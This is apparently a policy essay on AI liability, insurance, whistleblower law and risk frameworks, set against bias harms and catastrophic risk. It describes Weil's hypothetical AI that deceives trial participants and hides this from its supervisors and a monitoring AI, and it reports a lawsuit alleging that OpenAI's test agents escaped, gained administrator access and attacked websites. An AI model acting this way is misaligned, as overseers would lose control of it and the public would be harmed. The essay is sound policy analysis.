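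These third-party cases matter for catastrophic risk because the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be strangers to the developer too. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept that argument for a shooting, a developer could try it after a biological attack. The argument would be weaker there, because the developer would already have published a risk plan that describes exactly that danger.

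Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so over harms from the chatbot (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. The main charge in those eight suits is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also discuss agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. So the same Iowa court may have to consider both dangerous medical advice and escaped agents.

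A victory for the families would probably do little directly to reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have more reason to detect suicidal users and to make its models less flattering, but neither change would keep an AI agent inside a test environment. The lawsuits could help more by making internal documents public. The states allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. If internal records support that, they would be evidence about the company's tests for weapons and hacking as well as about its chatbot.

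### Why a catastrophe breaks the mechanism

Suppose a release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer has $50 billion in assets and no insurance, however, that is the most anyone can collect from it:

expected payout = chance of the harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

= 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million

The developer therefore has a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the expected loss. A $100 million precaution that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save society $500 million on average, but it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would lose money by taking it.

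The incentive to limit the damage is worse still. If another precaution would shrink the catastrophe from $1 trillion to $100 billion, society's expected loss would fall by $900 million. The developer would gain nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt it. As Weil put it in Noema, a company past that point has no financial reason to care about further harm. (Its managers may of course have other reasons, such as not wanting to kill people.)

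Strict liability makes a lawsuit easier to win, but the company still can't pay. Ordinary insurance may not cover the damages either. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI developers, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

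Small companies can reach the same limit without a catastrophe. If a hiring-software vendor with $2 million in assets wrongly rejects 10,000 people and owes each of them $500, it owes $5 million in total, most of which they will never receive.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that reveal the risk. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI meant to monitor it. The drug then harms 100 participants.

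The 100 participants have each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The court divides that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation.

American law doesn't allow this. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either about an AI accident. A legislature could change that rule. The size of the award may be a harder problem. $20 million is 200 times each participant's loss, and the US Supreme Court has held that few awards above a single-digit multiple will satisfy the Constitution. Legislators could explain in the statute why this case is different, but they couldn't override the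 Court.

No one knows how a jury would arrive at 0.2%, either. If the true figure were 0.02%, the award would be ten times too high. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on a similar estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a company could still face a $2 billion bill based on estimates from two experts who disagree.

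The proposal also needs smaller accidents to happen. In the earlier example, the developer should face an expected cost of $1 billion. If a revealing accident and a successful lawsuit were certain, an award of $1 billion would do. If there were only a 1-in-10 chance of such a lawsuit, the award would have to be $10 billion to have the same effect:

award needed = expected loss from the catastrophe ÷ chance of a successful lawsuit over a smaller accident

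If the chance of a revealing lawsuit is 1 in 100, the award would be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns, so the developer again could not pay in full. With these numbers, the scheme works fully only if that chance is at least 1 in 50. Weil concedes that liability deters poorly when developers expect few warning accidents, though he sees no strong reason to expect so few. His plan would work worst for a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage.

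Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to comments on his summary, and would tie punitive damages to how far the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That helps, but two people with identical injuries could then receive very different sums. A family whose son died after talking to a chatbot might get ordinary compensation, while the drug-trial participants became millionaires because their case involved a deceptive AI.

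Damages on this scale would probably also make companies less candid in their incident reports. Legislators who adopted Weil's plan would need to decide whether claimants could use those reports in court. They would weaken incident reporting if they allowed it and liability if they didn't.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would also make developers carry insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives another reason to require insurance. The developers that succeed may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because caution is slow and expensive. Premiums make even optimistic developers pay now for a risk that is remote and disputed.

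Trout bases his plan on how the United States insured nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators buy insurance and limited what they would have to pay after an accident. The limit was $560 million from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). Insurers formed a pool to share the risk.

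Trout proposes holding AI developers strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to sue everyone involved. The law would cap the developer's liability far above what it could pay on its own and require insurance up to the cap. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make companies scale back their activity rather than take more care. In the earlier example, insurance of $200 billion raises the expected payout from $50 million to $200 million. If the premium reflects the risk, the developer has four times the financial incentive to reduce it, although the public still bears $800 million of the expected loss.

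Price-Anderson's second layer applies when an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Every reactor operator in the country then contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Six AI companies worth $50 billion each could similarly promise a combined $300 billion.

A pool like this pays victims more, but it doesn't automatically make companies more careful. The company that caused the disaster would still lose at most its own $50 billion, and its competitors would pay the other $250 billion. Any extra caution has to come from pressure among the competitors, who now have a reason to watch each other. Trout describes this kind of pressure in the nuclear industry, whose operators run their own inspection body. After one utility ignored warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the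 chief executive lost his job.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the largest losses with the public. He argues that engineers know how to make reactors safe, so regulators can require them to do it. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he wants developers to bear the full risk until somebody does. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, at a lower figure. They disagree partly about whether the part of a trillion-dollar claim above a legal cap would influence a company that could never pay it. On the arithmetic above, it wouldn't, unless something like Weil's punitive damages made the company pay sooner.

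The nuclear record only partly supports Trout. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers seriously try to price the risk of each reactor site and have profited, but that limits on their policies protect them from truly catastrophic losses. The sums are also modest outside America. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the layers under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, as at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states. The paper also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes.

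That definition also matters for present harms. In 1988 Congress replaced state-law claims over nuclear incidents with a single federal claim. If an AI law did the same for critical occurrences, and defined them to include events that could easily have been worse, the victim of a small accident might lose her rights under state law because her case was thought to reveal a larger risk. A law could avoid this by leaving ordinary claims under state law and applying the special regime only to losses above, say, $1 billion. Compulsory insurance for ordinary claims would help present victims more, particularly people harmed by small vendors like the one that owed $5 million.

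### *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its escaped agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta did not rely on SB 53, a much newer law that the attack on Hugging Face had not triggered.

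The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately leaving out safeguards it builds into its public products. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's computers. According to the complaint, agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, and OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

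No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He called the incidents "misalignment", said OpenAI took them seriously, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

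California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest test so far of whether one body of law can deal with both kinds of harm. Several states already use consumer-protection law against OpenAI over chatbots, and California is now using it over loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't have to show that anyone died or that the damage reached $1 billion. He can use OpenAI's own assurances as evidence, which gives published safety plans more force than they have under the transparency laws alone. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

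The penalty for each violation is small. Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants the company to give up money it gained from the alleged violations.

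A court order could matter more than the money. An order to secure the test environment takes effect before any catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards. In that respect Bonta's suit avoids the problem that punitive damages and insurance try to solve. But a judge who orders OpenAI to contain its agents has to decide what counts as adequate containment, and then check that OpenAI provides it. The order would also bind only OpenAI, which partly supports Pusateri's complaint.

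The suit against five developers, filed a few days earlier, is an attempt to deal with that. It also uses the Unfair Competition Law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its plaintiffs come from both camps and include the consumer group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than Bonta because the law normally requires them to have lost money or property themselves.

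The nuisance claim is the less certain of Bonta's two claims. The state has to connect break-ins at particular organisations to a right that the whole public shares. It argues that any system connected to the internet could be next. A court might accept that, or it might decide, as an Oklahoma court did over opioids, that the legislature should deal with a new industrial danger.

### Europe's two directives

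The European Union planned two liability laws for AI but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped rejected job applicants, who rarely have access to the software used to screen them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

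The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, so the directive could apply to European lawsuits similar to the chatbot suits.

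The directive doesn't cover discrimination or damage to business property, and only individuals can claim under it, so neither the rejected applicant nor Hugging Face could use it. An agent that escaped during internal testing might fall outside it anyway, since the developer had not yet put that model on the market. The old law let national governments cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries at €70 million or more. The directive removes that option, but it doesn't require insurance, so a company's assets still limit how much it can pay.

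### Shields for companies that meet standards

Some bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow safety rules. Supporters argue that this gives companies certainty and a reason to accept demanding standards years before a court might have ruled. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients, provided that the developers publish technical documentation about the model and are not reckless.

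The two agendas can conflict over liability shields. Suppose a shield persuades every frontier developer to adopt strong tests for weapons and loss of control, and catastrophic risk falls. If the same certificate blocks claims over suicide or bad medical advice, developers have less reason to prevent those injuries, and some victims go uncompensated. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue her doctor, whose insurer might pay, but the developer would have less reason to fix the model, which the doctor can't do.

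A liability shield can also fail the safety community. Weil argues that strict liability encourages developers to invent better precautions, while a rule that rewards established practice encourages them to settle for that practice. This objection is serious for frontier AI, where established practice let agents escape dozens of times. But a shield gives up little deterrence against the largest disasters, because the threat of a lawsuit over $1 trillion is already mostly empty. It mainly gives up deterrence against ordinary injuries that companies can afford to pay for.

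The Senate's draft federal bill takes the opposite approach by placing a duty of care on AI companies, though its effect would depend on which state claims it displaced. Legislators who want a shield could limit it to the harms that the standard addresses, and make compliance evidence of care rather than a complete defence. A developer that passed a good test for biological weapons could then cite the result in a lawsuit over such a weapon made with its model, but not in one brought by the family of a teenager who died after talking to its chatbot.

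## Protection for employees who report risks

Outsiders know little about most of the incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI. Employees often know far more, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff for certain kinds of reports. People focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risk have both campaigned for stronger protections, because a company can hide a biased hiring tool as easily as an escaped AI agent.

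Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that one federal statute protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Employees of private companies rely on a patchwork of laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person, because running a risky test is not clearly illegal.

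The gap is smaller for present harms, since discrimination is often illegal already. But a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 may be lawful if the employer can show that it selects for skills the job requires. An employee who discovers the ratio can't easily tell whether she has found a crime, a civil violation or neither.

### Gebru at Google, exit agreements at OpenAI

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written about the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Google later fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had protested, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The company said Mitchell had broken its security rules. A law that protects only employees who report illegal acts would have done little for either woman,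 because the paper criticised a technology and did not describe any illegal conduct.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, grew out of complaints about discrimination inside companies. One of its main backers, Ifeoma Ozoma, had broken a confidentiality agreement to describe racial discrimination at Pinterest. The act stops employers from using settlement and severance agreements to silence people about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts in the workplace. It helps a woman who wants to disclose that her manager underpaid her because of her sex, but it may not help her disclose that the company's product treats people outside the company unfairly, since a court might not consider that an act "in the workplace".

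The safety community's best-known case concerns OpenAI's exit agreements, which required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, told senators that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to National Law Review, whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

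In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risky conduct that was still legal. Their list of risks ran from entrenched inequality to human extinction, so the protection they sought could help people worried about present harms as well as those worried about catastrophic risk. They wanted companies to let staff warn boards, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and to tolerate public disclosure if that failed.

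### Who may report what, and to whom

A whistleblower law must specify who is covered, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what happens if the employer retaliates. The table compares SB 53 with a federal bill and the European Union's rules. Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for its passage in October 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive dates from 2019 and has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

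| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers' employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | Current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer | Employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may report | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if it stems from a catastrophic risk; or a breach of SB 53 itself | A violation of federal law involving AI; "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security; or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act, and acts that defeat the purpose of those laws |
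| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Set by national law |

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is vague. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The definition generally excludes contractors, although frontier companies often hire them to test models.

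Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation. SB 53 made this law more useful by adding violations that any employee can report to the authorities. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published risk plan or makes a materially false statement about how it follows the plan.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold for reporting a danger. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. But a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the California Legislature defined it as a "foreseeable and material risk". The Public Press misreads the law when it claims that employees are protected only after harm has occurred. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require harm, but they determine which employees are covered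 and what companies must report.

New York's general law already protects employees who warn of a danger to public health or safety, and according to LawAI it covers significant harm to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Although New York has no special AI provision on this point, it protects people better than California, which has one.

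Employers rarely admit to retaliating, so a remedy may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up.

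California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, much less than the $1 million that a violation of SB 53's reporting duties can cost a company.

### An analyst and an engineer

Suppose an analyst at a hiring-software vendor finds that its tool gives women lower scores, and her managers tell her to drop the matter. Suppose also that an engineer at a frontier developer finds that an agent escaped from a test and ran on other people's computers for a day. Nobody was hurt, and his managers have kept it secret.

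SB 53 doesn't protect the analyst, because her employer isn't a frontier developer. It wouldn't protect her at OpenAI either, because discrimination doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law. California's general whistleblower law does protect her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the tool breaks discrimination law.

What the engineer can report depends on his job. If he manages this kind of risk, he can report the escape as long as he reasonably believes it reveals a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If he works on billing software, he has to point to a violation, and hiding a harmless escape may not be one unless SB 53's deception trigger applies. He might still have a violation to report if the developer assured the public that its agents were contained while hiding the escape, because that assurance may be a false statement about catastrophic risk.

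The federal bill would protect both of them in most cases. The analyst could report a violation of federal discrimination law. The engineer could report his managers' failure to respond to a danger, whatever his job, and would not have to predict 50 casualties. The analyst would still be unprotected if the tool was unfair but lawful, or broke only a state law such as Colorado's, because discrimination on its own is not obviously a danger to public safety, public health or national security.

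In Europe the analyst would have to wait until December 2027, when the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools start. The directive's own list of subjects omits employment discrimination, although it includes data protection and member states can add to it. The engineer could already report a suspected breach of the duties on developers of the most advanced models. He would need only reasonable grounds for believing that the breach had occurred, so his claim could succeed even though it is unsettled whether the Act covers escapes during research. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report to the EU's AI Office, but national courts enforce the directive, so he could hardly expect a European court to get his job back.

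Reports of present harms have led to retaliation claims. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) covers a man whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' benefit claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs approved his blog about it and then let him go.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In October, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

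We can learn little from these resignations about whether the legal protections work, since both men left in order to speak. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later. So he had no violation to report, and probably no specific danger either. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and no whistleblower law would have compensated him for losing it.

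Robinson complained that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then fixes them. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He may well be right, but a regulator would struggle to find a violation in his complaint.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public statements, so his freedom to speak may depend less on the law than on Anthropic's culture or how hard he would be to replace, and a junior employee can't count on either of those.

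A better test would be the case of an employee who reported a specific danger to the authorities and then lost their job. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions no link to Robinson's departure. Whether a law would have protected the three researchers depends largely on what they disclosed and to whom. Employees who stayed silent are even harder to count.

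### Trade secrets and bad faith

Companies worry that protected employees will reveal trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the protections unfairly.

The risk to trade secrets depends more on who receives a report than on who sends it. SB 53 protects reports made to officials and to people inside the company, exempts those reports from the public records law, and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them. Contractors who use these channels are no more likely than employees to inform a competitor. Concern about trade secrets therefore justifies caution about public disclosure, but it is a poor reason to exclude contractors.

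Bad-faith reports are a harder problem. An employee who expects to be fired might file a report to make dismissal harder, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence of its real reasons. Both SB 53 and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, which excludes invented dangers. The federal bill also adopts the procedure for aviation whistleblowers, under which an employee who files a frivolous or bad-faith retaliation complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal costs. An employee with a grudge and solid evidence keeps her protection, and should, because her motives don't reduce the danger she reports.

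Under SB 53, covered employees may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. If the company works out who sent an honest but poorly supported report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.

### What happened to the consensus

Whistleblower protection has unusually broad support. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led an effort to preempt state AI laws, introduced the House version of the federal whistleblower bill, according to LawAI.

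Much of that support was for the idea or an early draft. SB 53 originally covered contractors, board members and every employee. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Scott Wiener later said he couldn't recall the details. Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, had backed the early version and were disappointed by the result.

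The federal bill preserves more of the consensus, but it also leaves employees under some pressure not to report. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't address threats to immigration status, which are powerful against an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on his job. The bill also makes gagging clauses unenforceable against protected reports but doesn't forbid companies to write them, and an employee who reads one may believe it is binding. AIWI would ban such clauses and protect public disclosure as a last resort.

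As enacted, SB 53's special protection is independent, because it helps people report catastrophic risk but gives the analyst no added protection. The federal bill would serve both aims, at little public cost beyond investigating complaints. To cover the analyst fully, Congress would have to add serious discrimination to the list of reportable dangers. Otherwise, she would have to decide whether the tool was illegal before reporting it.

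## Risk-management frameworks that cover both kinds of harm

An employee's warning about a biased tool or an escaped agent achieves little unless someone at the company is responsible for acting on it. A risk-management framework is a written procedure that makes named people responsible for each step of handling risk: identifying what could go wrong, measuring how likely and how bad each harm would be, reducing unacceptable harms, and reviewing the results.

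A government can easily put bias and biological weapons in one risk-management framework because the same procedure suits almost any harm. At the vendor of a hiring tool, a product manager might identify bias against women as a risk, and a data scientist might measure an impact ratio of 0.6. An executive decides that this is too low, engineers retrain the tool, and the data scientist measures again six months later. A frontier developer can follow the same steps for biological weapons, with virologists helping to measure the risk. However, putting both harms in one framework doesn't guarantee that companies will work on both.

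### NIST's list of twelve risks

The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST says the framework took 18 months to develop and involved more than 240 organisations. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", a company documents who is responsible for what, and NIST wants senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

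NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document for generative AI, lists twelve risks. These include easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as well as harmful bias, leaks of personal data, hacking and sexual deepfakes. Weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical and their entry begins with "CBRN". NIST lets each organisation decide how much to spend on each risk.

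NIST's list omits loss of control because it covers only risks with some evidence behind them, not speculative ones from more advanced future systems. That was defensible in July 2024, but a company relying on the list today would have no entry for an agent that escapes its test environment.

NIST also points out a difficulty in measuring bias. A harm makes someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, so measuring it requires choosing a baseline. Suppose human recruiters used to advance 25% of women and 50% of men, and a new tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men. Women do better than they did with human recruiters but still worse than men. NIST deals with this by highlighting cases in which someone is worse off than she would have been without any AI. These examples are hard to dispute, but they would not include this recruiting tool.

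The framework's treatment of present harms may soon shrink. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST describes the framework as "being revised" and has not yet replaced the 2023 version. The instruction doesn't mention harmful bias or weapons, so both could stay. But it probably does affect the framework's advice that companies prioritise diversity and inclusion when managing AI risk. Without that advice, a vendor could still check for bias but have fewer staff likely to notice, for example, that a blind applicant can't complete a video interview.

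The NIST framework is voluntary, so its force depends largely on other laws. A large frontier developer could cite it at length in its SB 53 risk plan without mentioning bias, because the plan has to cover only catastrophic risk.

### How discrimination moved through the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more force, because signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* reports that the first draft included alignment with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights among its six principles. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for these developers but moved discrimination, privacy and other risks to fundamental rights to an optional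 list.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), explained that after the move, developers had to define levels of danger, including one they would never accept, for compulsory risks but not for optional ones. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had selected, and did not have to check whether it had left any out.

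One of the drafters' reasons was that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. They reasoned that discrimination does not qualify if a small, old model can discriminate just as badly. CDT replied that the Act's recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This finding counts directly against the drafters' argument, but only for one kind of bias.

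The drafters also argued that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.
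- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind the vendor of a hiring tool, but the vendor must deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing information. It may be unable to fix a bias in the model underneath.

The draft also did not require the model's developer to tell the vendor which bias checks it had run. The argument from other laws has since weakened because the EU has postponed its rules for hiring tools.

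A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), dealt with a more practical defence, that the Code should build on safety frameworks companies already had. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. They replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. They feared that the drafters were under pressure to cut the Code down so that more companies would sign it. (Meta refused to sign anyway.)

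The final version of July 2025 was a compromise. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw up a longer list of possible risks, using examples that include discrimination and privacy. The table shows how the treatment of four harms changed.

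| Harm | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Optional | Every signatory considers it; full assessment is conditional |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Optional | Every signatory considers them; full assessment is conditional |
| Environmental damage | Not listed | Every signatory considers it; full assessment is conditional |

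To meet the condition, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Bias in a model used by hundreds of hiring tools could easily meet the last two requirements. But the developer can argue that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because older models also score women lower. The developer then has no duty under the chapter to test for bias or decide how much is acceptable.

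The drafters' legal reading therefore survived. Representatives of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act had objected to it in March 2025, but the Act's use of the word "specific" supports it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they designed it for only 5 to 15 developers, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

Companies may cover only the risks they are required to cover. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, for example, has the same four categories. OpenAI may well test for bias elsewhere, but it doesn't commit to a limit on bias in the framework.

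### Why one score doesn't work

A company that lists both bias and weapons among its risks has to decide which to work on first. The usual method is to multiply each risk's severity by its probability. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two, and the EU Code requires developers to estimate both.

Suppose bias in a frontier model causes the hiring tools that use it to make 100,000 wrongful rejections a year, each costing the applicant $5,000. The harm is $500 million a year and practically certain. Suppose also that the model might help someone carry out an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. All these figures are invented.

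expected harm = severity × probability

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm from the attack | Expected harm from bias | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | $400 million | $500 million | Bias |
| 0.05% | $500 million | $500 million | Tie |
| 0.06% | $600 million | $500 million | Attack |

A change of 0.02 percentage points reverses the order, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. At 0.05% a year, such attacks would happen about once in 2,000 years, so the company learns almost nothing from a few years without one. Two careful experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, so one could put the expected harm far below that of bias and the other far above it.

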